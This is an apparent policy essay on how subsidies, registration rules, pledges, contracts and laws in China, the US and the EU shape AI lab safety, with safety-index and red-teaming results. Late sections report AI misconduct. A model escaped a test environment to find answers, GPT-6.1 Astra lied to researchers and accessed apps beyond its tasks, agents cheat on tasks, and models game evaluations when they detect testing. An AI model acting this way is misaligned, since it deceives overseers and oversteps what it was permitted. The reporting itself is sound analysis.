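The state's purchases can change what companies sell to other customers. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies facial-recognition firms with police contracts. Firms that work for police forces with many cameras can train their software on far more video than firms that work for forces with few, so the paper compares how much new software each group produced before and after winning its contracts.

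The firms with data-rich contracts later developed significantly more commercial software than the other contract winners. Comparing winners with each other removes much of the selection effect, since a firm good enough to win any police contract might have grown quickly anyway. The comparison can't remove all of it, because police forces with more cameras might also pick more promising firms.

Cheng and Lim doubt that Chinese firms get free use of government data. They find that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how firms use this data, and that firms often use public, synthetic or privately collected data instead. Both findings could be right, because the economists studied contracts from before China's 2021 data and privacy laws, and a firm that must hand back the video may still keep the software and expertise it developed with it.

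In the American cases, a safety term in a government contract often had little effect on the product sold to the public. The Chinese contracts had more effect because they gave firms something they could use in products for other customers. A government that wanted safer models might copy this by giving contractors test material, such as records of real cyberattacks. But Beraja and colleagues counted software products and did not measure their safety.

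### Vouchers for computing power and models

Chinese cities budget for compute vouchers, which help companies train or run their own models, and model vouchers, which pay part of the cost of using somebody else's. Shanghai announced 600m yuan ($84m) of compute vouchers and 300m yuan of model vouchers (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025)). In July 2024 Hangzhou raised its compute vouchers to 250m yuan a year (Hangzhou Municipal Government's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024)). Shenzhen's yearly limits are 500m yuan for training and 100m yuan for using models, according to Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development*.

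The terms vary by place. Shenzhen's come from its Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau and from its Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026) sets the terms for E-Town, a development zone in Beijing. The municipal government of Zhuhai, a southern city, published a draft, *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025).

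| Voucher | Share of the bill | Most a company can get | A main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, models, 2025 | Up to 50% | 5m yuan | Someone else's model |
| Shenzhen, training, 2026 | Up to 50%, or 60% for start-ups | 10m yuan | No ties to the computing supplier |
| Shenzhen, models | Part of the purchase cost | Normally 1m yuan a year, at most 2m | Registered model |
| E-Town, models, 2026 | Up to 50% | 5m yuan | Registered model, no resale |
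| Zhuhai, computing, 2025 draft | Up to 50%, or 60% for registered developers | 10m yuan a year | Purchase through the city's platform |

Shanghai's compute vouchers cover up to 30% of the cost of renting compute, according to the city, though Tom's Hardware reports 80%. The city continued the vouchers this year with a new call for applications (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026).

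These sums matter to a small company but not to a frontier lab. Ten million yuan (about $1.4m) would rent 64 AI processors for a year at $2.50 an hour each, or 128 if the company matched the city's money. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's article says that vouchers can support small specialised models but not the training of large general-purpose ones, and that the biggest companies dominate access to advanced computing clusters.

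A compute voucher is also close to a general subsidy. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a general subsidy makes a race safer only if safety keeps up as models grow. A start-up that rents twice as many chips with a voucher can use all the extra ones to make its model more capable.

### What a registered model gains

Shenzhen's model voucher is more interesting for safety policy because the customer gets the money but the developer has to meet the condition. A business can claim the voucher only for a model registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. If two developers each charge 1m yuan for a year's use of similar models, and only one model is registered, E-Town's 50% voucher would cut the customer's cost for the registered model to 500,000 yuan. The other developer would have to halve its price to match that.

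Zhuhai's draft would pay developers directly. A company that spends 10m yuan a year on computing would get 5m yuan back, or 6m if it had registered a generative AI service or certain kinds of algorithm. Registration would be worth most, about 1.7m yuan a year, to a company spending just under 17m. A company that spends 20m or more would get the maximum of 10m whether or not it registered, so the bonus gives the largest developers no reason to register.

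Other places pay companies for registration itself. Shenzhen's Longgang district offers 2m yuan each to the first ten specialised models that perform well and pass national registration (Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施*). One demonstration zone pays up to 1m yuan for a company's first registration, according to rules that appeared on the technology news site Laoyaoba. EyeShenzhen (2026) describes plans for public service centres that would guide companies through registration and help them evaluate their models' security.

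The law already requires registration for many public chatbots, so much of this money rewards companies for obeying it. The vouchers could have more effect on developers that sell only to other businesses. These developers may have no legal duty to register, because the main regulation covers services offered to the public, but a model voucher gives them a commercial reason to do so. The local rules set out budgets and rates but don't show how many developers registered because of them. Researchers could investigate this by comparing registrations in places that attached the condition with those in places that didn't.

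The Shenzhen measures run for two years from late December 2024, according to The Star's *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry* (2024). They are therefore due to expire this month unless the city renews them.

### What registration tests

A developer assesses its own model and sends the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which can run its own tests before the national office decides whether the model passes. The main guide to passing has been a 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

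The 2024 standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the government as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. The training data is also checked.

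Some of this is safety work by any standard, such as making chatbots give fewer dangerous medical answers. But much of it is censorship, and a model can become more obedient to the Communist Party without becoming less dangerous. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

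Registration also leaves out most of the risks that worry people about frontier models. The 2024 standard instructed developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for any of these. A model could answer the 1,000 questions well and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The label is also a weak sign of special care, because 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

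The link between the subsidies and the test may be useful. If the regulator also tested whether models help with cyberattacks, every voucher that requires a registered model would immediately start rewarding developers that passed, without any city having to change its rules.

### Waste and subsidy-seeking

China's local subsidies have a long history of waste. In 2016 the finance ministry named five vehicle makers that had fraudulently obtained about 1bn yuan in electric-vehicle subsidies. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. That July, Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

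A compute voucher wastes less than it seems to if the city already has machines that would otherwise sit idle. But vouchers also create demand that makes a bad investment harder to recognize.

The terms suggest which abuses officials expect. Shenzhen, Shanghai and E-Town won't pay for purchases from an affiliated company. Without that rule, a company could rent computing worth 10m yuan from its own subsidiary, have the subsidiary bill it for 20m, and claim half back, so the city would cover the whole real cost. E-Town also forbids resale, and Shenzhen bars companies from claiming twice for the same project or hiring agents to apply for them.

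Shenzhen's industry bureau pays only after the work is complete, and its procedure includes expert review, audits and site visits. These checks can confirm that a company bought the service, but not whether it would have bought it anyway.

The competition itself also creates waste. If one city offers 50% and its neighbour offers 60%, a start-up may move its office across the boundary without doing any more research. Poorer inland cities may struggle to keep paying, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's article.

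### Death ceilings

So far, local officials have had good reasons to promote AI but weak reasons to make it safer. Beijing could change that by judging them on AI safety, as it did with accidents. Ray Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined the results of judging officials on accidents in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017).

From 2004, the central government gave each province yearly "death ceilings", with separate limits for different kinds of accident. Officials could hurt their chances of promotion if their province reported more deaths than its ceiling.

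Accidents depend partly on luck, so accurate figures should fall on both sides of a ceiling. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 500 accidental deaths and actually averages 500 a year. The count would typically vary by about 22 by chance alone. Across many such provinces and years, reports of 505 should be about as common as reports of 495. Fisman and Wang instead found that the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling, for every kind of accident.

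Officials could have caused some of this drop by preventing deaths, for example by closing mines for the last weeks of a bad year. But nobody can control road deaths precisely enough to stop just below a limit, so it seems much more likely that some officials left deaths out of the count.

The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, as we would expect if the officials closest to the mines and roads had started to care more about safety. However, officials had a reason to hide deaths, so the reported figures may be unreliable.

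A similar programme for AI would probably have worse data. A dead miner has a family and usually a hospital record, while a model that gets into another company's system may leave evidence only in the developer's own logs. If Beijing judged mayors by the number of AI incidents in their cities, the mayors and the labs would both want to hide them. It would be better to collect reports from victims and outside researchers and send them to a national office whose staff gain nothing from a low count.

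### Where frontier safety appears

Local policies contain little about the most dangerous abilities of advanced models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, found that policies in the country's three biggest AI centres mainly aimed to speed up development, with some provisions on ethics and testing.

The word "safety" in more recent terms can mislead. Shenzhen's 2026 training voucher has a clause on legal compliance in ethics and technological safety, but it applies to the applicant, which is the company that supplied the computing power, not the one that trained the model. The zone in Laoyaoba's account gives some of its rent subsidies and growth awards only to companies with no "major safety accident", a phrase that in Chinese regulations usually refers to events such as fires and building collapses.

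National institutions have done more. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes Chinese AI policy as layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The less binding layers can later affect the more binding ones, as happened when officials used the 2024 standard for registration.

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and models that deceive their developers or copy themselves. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line", a warning level at which developers should strengthen safeguards, and a "red line", at which they should suspend development or deployment. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the lab also published evaluations that build on best practice elsewhere.

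No company has to follow the framework. Its best route to influence may be the lab's director, who chairs the AI safety group at TC260, the national committee that wrote the 2024 standard (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). TC260 has since made the safety of AI agents one of its six priorities for 2026. A report from the committee proposed eight new standards for agents. The report deals mostly with problems such as data leaks, but it also includes some measures for limiting an agent's autonomy and intervening when it goes wrong (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

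CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs safety evaluations and gives certificates to products that pass. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invited companies to sign up for this year's round. A certificate can help a company win customers, so the program works like a small, optional version of registration. But as with other optional rewards, companies that expect to fail will probably stay away.

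According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one evaluator, a state-affiliated think tank that is apparently CAICT, accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. It also found that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. That finding is more useful than another certificate because officials can use it to decide which test to add.

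Official concern seems to have grown in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's bulletin *AI Safety in China* report that in September the AI regulator warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and that TC260 issued version 3.0 of its safety governance framework. In October the bulletin reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had a new safety department. However, the warning and the framework are still directional signals, and ByteDance's department is only a practice.

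### The pledge by 17 companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety. The commitments resemble those that American labs made at the White House in 2023.

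Companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, this time through the China AI Safety and Development Association. China presents the association as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The renewed commitments put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. The conference had strong official backing, with a speech by Premier Li Qiang and a plenary session on AI safety (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

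DeepSeek, one of China's most important developers, did not sign the second version. That looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the company stopped working on safety. A Concordia bulletin from October 2026 described how DeepSeek tries to stop its agents from cheating on tasks to earn a better score.

It is unclear how voluntary such a pledge is in China. A company may sign because a state-linked body has asked it to, and the government can later offer it subsidies or investigate it. This pressure might make Chinese companies take their promises more seriously than American companies do. It might also make them sign whatever officials suggest and then do what officials care about most, which has usually been growth and control of political content. China Media Project warns that the Party's long-term aims limit what individual companies and scientists can do.

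The commitments set no risk thresholds, so they are weaker on paper than the Seoul promises. AI Frontiers reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled those promises. But Chinese labs have begun to take some visible steps. In August 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model and restricted the model's most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

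### Why Moonshot removed hacking material from its model

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, went further in October 2026. Before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not intended to teach the model to hack. The model had learned this from security material in its general training data and from security exercises among its practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

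Moonshot then tested the effect by giving the model a short hint and the source code of real programs with recently disclosed flaws, such as the Linux kernel. To succeed, the model had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but left it a very capable hacker. The previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3% of tasks, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the increase. Anyone with the weights could also train the model on hacking material again.

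This is still better evidence than most safety announcements provide, because Moonshot tested the same model with and without the precaution. The result counts as a safety outcome, though it is modest and comes from the company's own test.

Maier reports that Moonshot said it held back the full version of K3.1 Pro so that its open release wouldn't push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot's scores are consistent with that aim. The full version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, but the released version is not. Holding back the full version benefits the public less, though, because criminals can already download DeepSeek's model.

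The government had been sending signals for months. In July, officials met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open ones (RANE, *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The same month, Xi called for openness in AI and also for security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals.

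About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). A columnist in The Straits Times thought Beijing was showing that it could shut off the supply of open models without doing so (*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026)). Beijing has reasons to keep supplying them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which is not a neutral observer, concluded that China spreads its open models deliberately to make other countries depend on them.

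The draft controls can't have caused Moonshot's decision by themselves. The company removed data at two stages of training and compared the result with another version. For a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, that work would take much longer than a week. The meetings in July were early enough that they could have influenced the decision, since a company that expected controls on hacking tools would want to show that its model wasn't one.

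Moonshot also faced pressure from abroad. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it broke out of a test environment to look up the answers online. Forkast reports that American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot wants foreign customers, who might avoid a model with that reputation. Z.ai's staged release had also given Moonshot a Chinese rival to match.

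Any of these could have influenced Moonshot, and so could sincere concern among its staff. AsiaOne and Maier report no subsidy, contract or official instruction behind the decision. The timing makes a threat of export controls a plausible influence, but no good evidence links China's local vouchers or registration rules to the decision. A city that wanted more companies to do the same could pay for the same comparison Moonshot ran, with and without the dangerous data, and require developers to publish the results.

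## Whether incentives show up in the measured safety of AI labs

Moonshot measured the effect of one precaution on one model. To find out whether incentives make labs safer in general, researchers would have to measure many labs the same way and keep doing so as incentives change. Several organisations now measure labs regularly, but they measure different things.

### What each measure captures

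The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mainly grades practices and disclosure. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. A lab that does good work in private gets little credit. For example, the index can't compare how well labs protect their model weights, because labs rarely disclose this. The institute also advocates in these debates, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes.

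Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests the models themselves. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and started with 15 developers, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so the index can rise while safeguards improve. For example, if a new model's safeguards fail half as often as the old model's, but the help it gives when they fail is four times as dangerous, the risk doubles.

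Two other groups attack models to see whether their safeguards hold. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The company keeps its test questions private so they stay out of training data.

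Government reports cover what models can do more than how careful labs are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published less since June, when officials reportedly told it to stop releasing assessments.

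ChinAI reports that the Chinese think tank CAICT rated two coding models as high risk. CAICT and Ant Group also found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of danger, since Chinese regulators treat a lot of political speech as sensitive.

Incident records have the opposite problem to the safety index, because they depend on what becomes public. The OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes three American labs working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models, which is not an accident in the ordinary sense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that documented incidents are increasing, but the count could rise even if each use were becoming safer, because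 more people use AI each year and more journalists write about it.

### The latest results

On the safety index, where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Mistral, the only company from the EU, came last with 0.33. The American labs averaged 1.78 and the Chinese labs 0.74.

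Most of this gap is in what labs write down and publish. American and Chinese labs score similarly on Current Harms, which comes closest of the index's six areas to measuring outcomes. It covers models' scores on safety benchmarks and the harm companies' products have reportedly caused, but also privacy and military work. If we convert the letter grades to points, the American labs average about 1.5 and the Chinese labs about 1.4, though both groups are small and an F for xAI pulls the American average down.

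Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of its monitor three weeks earlier, so a change in method could explain part of the rise. Even if the rise is real, the two reports are compatible, because models became much more capable over the same period.

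Safeguards also differ widely between labs. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four American models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

By November, according to Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one success 13% of the time against the first model and 44% against the second. A year earlier, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had put skilled attackers' chance of success within ten attempts at about half. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but neither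 result suggests that labs have solved the problem.

The table sets these results beside the incentives described in earlier sections.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main incentives | Federal contracts and official goodwill | Free supercomputer time, grants and a frontier-model competition | Vouchers for computing power and models, cash for registration |
| Safety terms attached | Bias checks in some contracts, audits promised under the accord | Compliance with the AI Act, ethics review of grants | Registration, which mainly tests a chatbot's answers |
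| Binding rules alongside | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Registration of many public chatbots |
| Published safety frameworks, June 2026 | All five labs in the index | None from Mistral, the only lab in the index | None from the three labs in the index |
| Overall index score | 0.65 to 2.66 | 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Current Harms grade | F to B- | F | D- to C- |
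| Other test results | Two models held and two broke for under $300 | Weak benchmark scores at Mistral | Moonshot's data removal cut its model's hacking score from 90.5% to 81.0% |

### Labs with the same incentives

The table doesn't show that American incentives work best, because the gap between Anthropic and xAI, which work under the same federal government, is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. An incentive that applies equally to both can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Part of xAI's fall may be due to disclosure, since for the first time it did not return the institute's survey.

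Federal contracts differ between labs, but the differences match the safety scores poorly. Anthropic had the highest score three months after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms and sold Grok to agencies for almost nothing, had the lowest score of the five American labs. Five companies are too few to show that losing contracts makes a lab safer, and Anthropic had built up its practices long before the dispute. More likely, federal purchasing had little effect on safety because agencies required very little of it.

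The index also can't yet show any effects of the September accord, because its evidence ends almost four months before the companies signed. The institute publishes about twice a year, so the next edition should be the first to cover the early effects.

### Other reasons a lab might become safer

Concordia's contrast between misuse and loss of control is a useful test, because a good explanation should account for both halves of it.

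Growing capability explains the misuse half quite well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Official pledges may still have helped, because under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to decide in advance how they would respond to such a result.

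The measurements also become less reliable as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues say that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only during tests would improve its lab's scores without making anyone safer.

Customer demand explains less of AI labs' safety work than one might expect. Businesses don't want AI agents that cheat, yet in Gray Swan's tests Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. If customers were driving most safety work, problems like this should be improving faster than safeguards against weapons, which matter little to a company that wants help with its accounts. Concordia found that the weapons safeguards were improving faster. However, this may be because cheating and other loss-of-control problems are harder to fix. A lab can block questions about nerve agents by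 putting a filter around a model, but to change what an AI agent tries to do, it has to change the model itself.

Incentives could produce the same contrast. Officials and outside testers can easily measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request, so labs may focus on refusals, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory of a worker with two tasks predicts. The published results fit both accounts. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how labs divide their safety staff, but labs don't publish that information.

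Lawsuits mostly give labs a strong reason to protect teenagers and people in distress, but little reason to work on bioweapons or rogue agents. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they link to chatbots. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes more relevant lawsuits over loss of control, but they date from November, too late to have affected any of the results above.

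Investors don't seem to have applied much pressure. On 18 November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. The company went public the next day and raised more than $81bn, a record. It might have raised more without the criticism, but the episode gives other labs little reason to fear that investors will punish them for taking risks.

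Staff can press for safety from inside a lab or leave in protest. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes safety researchers publicly quitting OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. Labs need these researchers, so the threat of losing them may be an incentive, but once they leave, the lab has fewer people to do safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic later got the two best scores in the index, so resignations don't reliably identify the least careful labs.

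Public incidents have not consistently led to better safeguards either. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children on a large scale. The scandal gave xAI an obvious reason to improve its safeguards, but FAR.AI still found them easy to break eight weeks after the index's evidence closed.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution than a pledge, because a lab gives up something real when it holds back a finished model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The model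 had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI signed the White House accord a day later, too late for its promises to be the cause. Direct federal pressure is a more plausible cause. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. By September OpenAI had good reason to think officials might interfere with a release they disliked. But those officials were mainly worried about the models' hacking ability, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's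 problem was that it didn't follow instructions.

The law gave OpenAI another reason for caution. California can fine a company up to $1m for breaking its own published framework, which is trivial for a company of this size. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to impose fines of 3% of turnover, which for OpenAI would be at least $600m, based on its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. However, it isn't clear that releasing the model would have broken either law, since a model can fail a company's internal tests and still be legal to release.

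OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay. The new model's main selling point was that it could handle more work without supervision, and few businesses would want to leave an agent unsupervised if it lies and opens apps without permission. The delay cost OpenAI little, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had a strong product to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November, so if OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, it lost between two and seven weeks.

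The commercial reason and OpenAI's own standards probably explain most of the decision, though fear of federal intervention may have contributed. No contract, grant or prize seems to have played a part. OpenAI's records could show whether this is right. If the company wrote its alignment standard before June and applied it unchanged in September, the government probably had little influence on the decision. If it tightened the standard after the Commerce Department's order, federal pressure would look much more important.

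Some of the danger also remains after a release is cancelled, because staff can still use the model inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had been completed only "after some period of broad internal use". That period could be the riskiest for a model that exceeds its instructions.

### Practices that followed a legal duty

Safety frameworks allow a rough comparison between incentives and law. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026. By June, all five American labs in the index had published one, while Mistral and the three Chinese labs had not.

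The American labs had already published versions of these documents in 2025 or earlier, so the law didn't cause them to exist, but it may have affected how the labs maintained them. The Future of Life Institute found that the five labs published fuller or updated frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, the number of signatories with a framework stayed at 12 from May to December 2025.

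But the same labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped their most demanding pledge, which was to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is what the race models predict. The law required a framework but let each lab decide how strict to make it, so a lab could weaken its pledge and still comply.

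The difference between a duty and a promise is clearer in incident reporting. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, depending on the harm. California's limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The White House's task force was only starting to set up a reporting system in October, when it gave the job to Emil Michael, so a lab with an incident that month would not have known what it had to report to the federal government.

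The public has learned little from these systems so far because the reports go to officials. California must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027, which will at least show how many incidents labs report.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee a good result either. The AI Act applies to Mistral, which came last in the index. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone under the Act until two months after the index stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's score reflects its practices before fines were possible. If the threat of fines matters, Mistral's practices should improve more over the next year or so than those of similar labs that the Act doesn't cover.

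### A study that could isolate an effect

Researchers could measure the effect of an incentive if it applied to some labs and not others. Suppose the US government adds a clause to its AI contracts that requires strong safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. An outside tester attacks every lab's models each month, starting well before the government announces the clause. Over the following year, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from 6% to 3% at the labs with contracts, and from 6% to 5% at the others. The estimated effect is

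(3 − 6) − (5 − 6) = −2 percentage points

A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed all three points to the clause. Judging by the other labs, one of those points would probably have come anyway, from better techniques or public pressure. This reasoning works only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without the clause, so the tester needs a long record from before it took effect.

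The tester should attack the version that labs sell to the public as well as the government's version, to find out whether other customers benefit. It should also track a problem the clause doesn't mention, such as how often agents cheat. If cheating falls as much at the contractors as the problem the clause covers, they are probably improving for some reason other than the clause. If cheating rises, they may have moved staff from that problem to the one in the clause.

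Testing enough attacks would be easy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 6% to 3%, the tester needs about 750 attempts before the incentive and 750 after, and Gray Swan has already collected 8.5 million attack conversations. Finding enough labs would be harder. If the government chose three of six labs at random, there would be 20 possible selections, so even if the incentive had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the chosen labs were the three that improved most. With five of ten labs, the chance would be 1 in 252.

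The government is unlikely to choose suppliers at random, but it could randomise when each existing contract gets the clause. Contract dates already create some variation in that timing. xAI's agreement could run until March 2027 without the "unbiased AI" terms that new contracts have to include, so a researcher could compare its models' political bias with other suppliers' before and after that date. This comparison might underestimate the clause's effect if xAI changed its models in advance, or if labs without the clause copied those with it.

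A larger study could look at the software firms and consultancies that build federal products on the labs' models. There are many of them, so a purchasing clause that reached them at different times would provide a much bigger sample. Researchers could record which models these firms chose and what they demanded from the labs. This would show whether the clause changes what the labs' customers ask for, which has to happen before a term passed down the supply chain can change the models.
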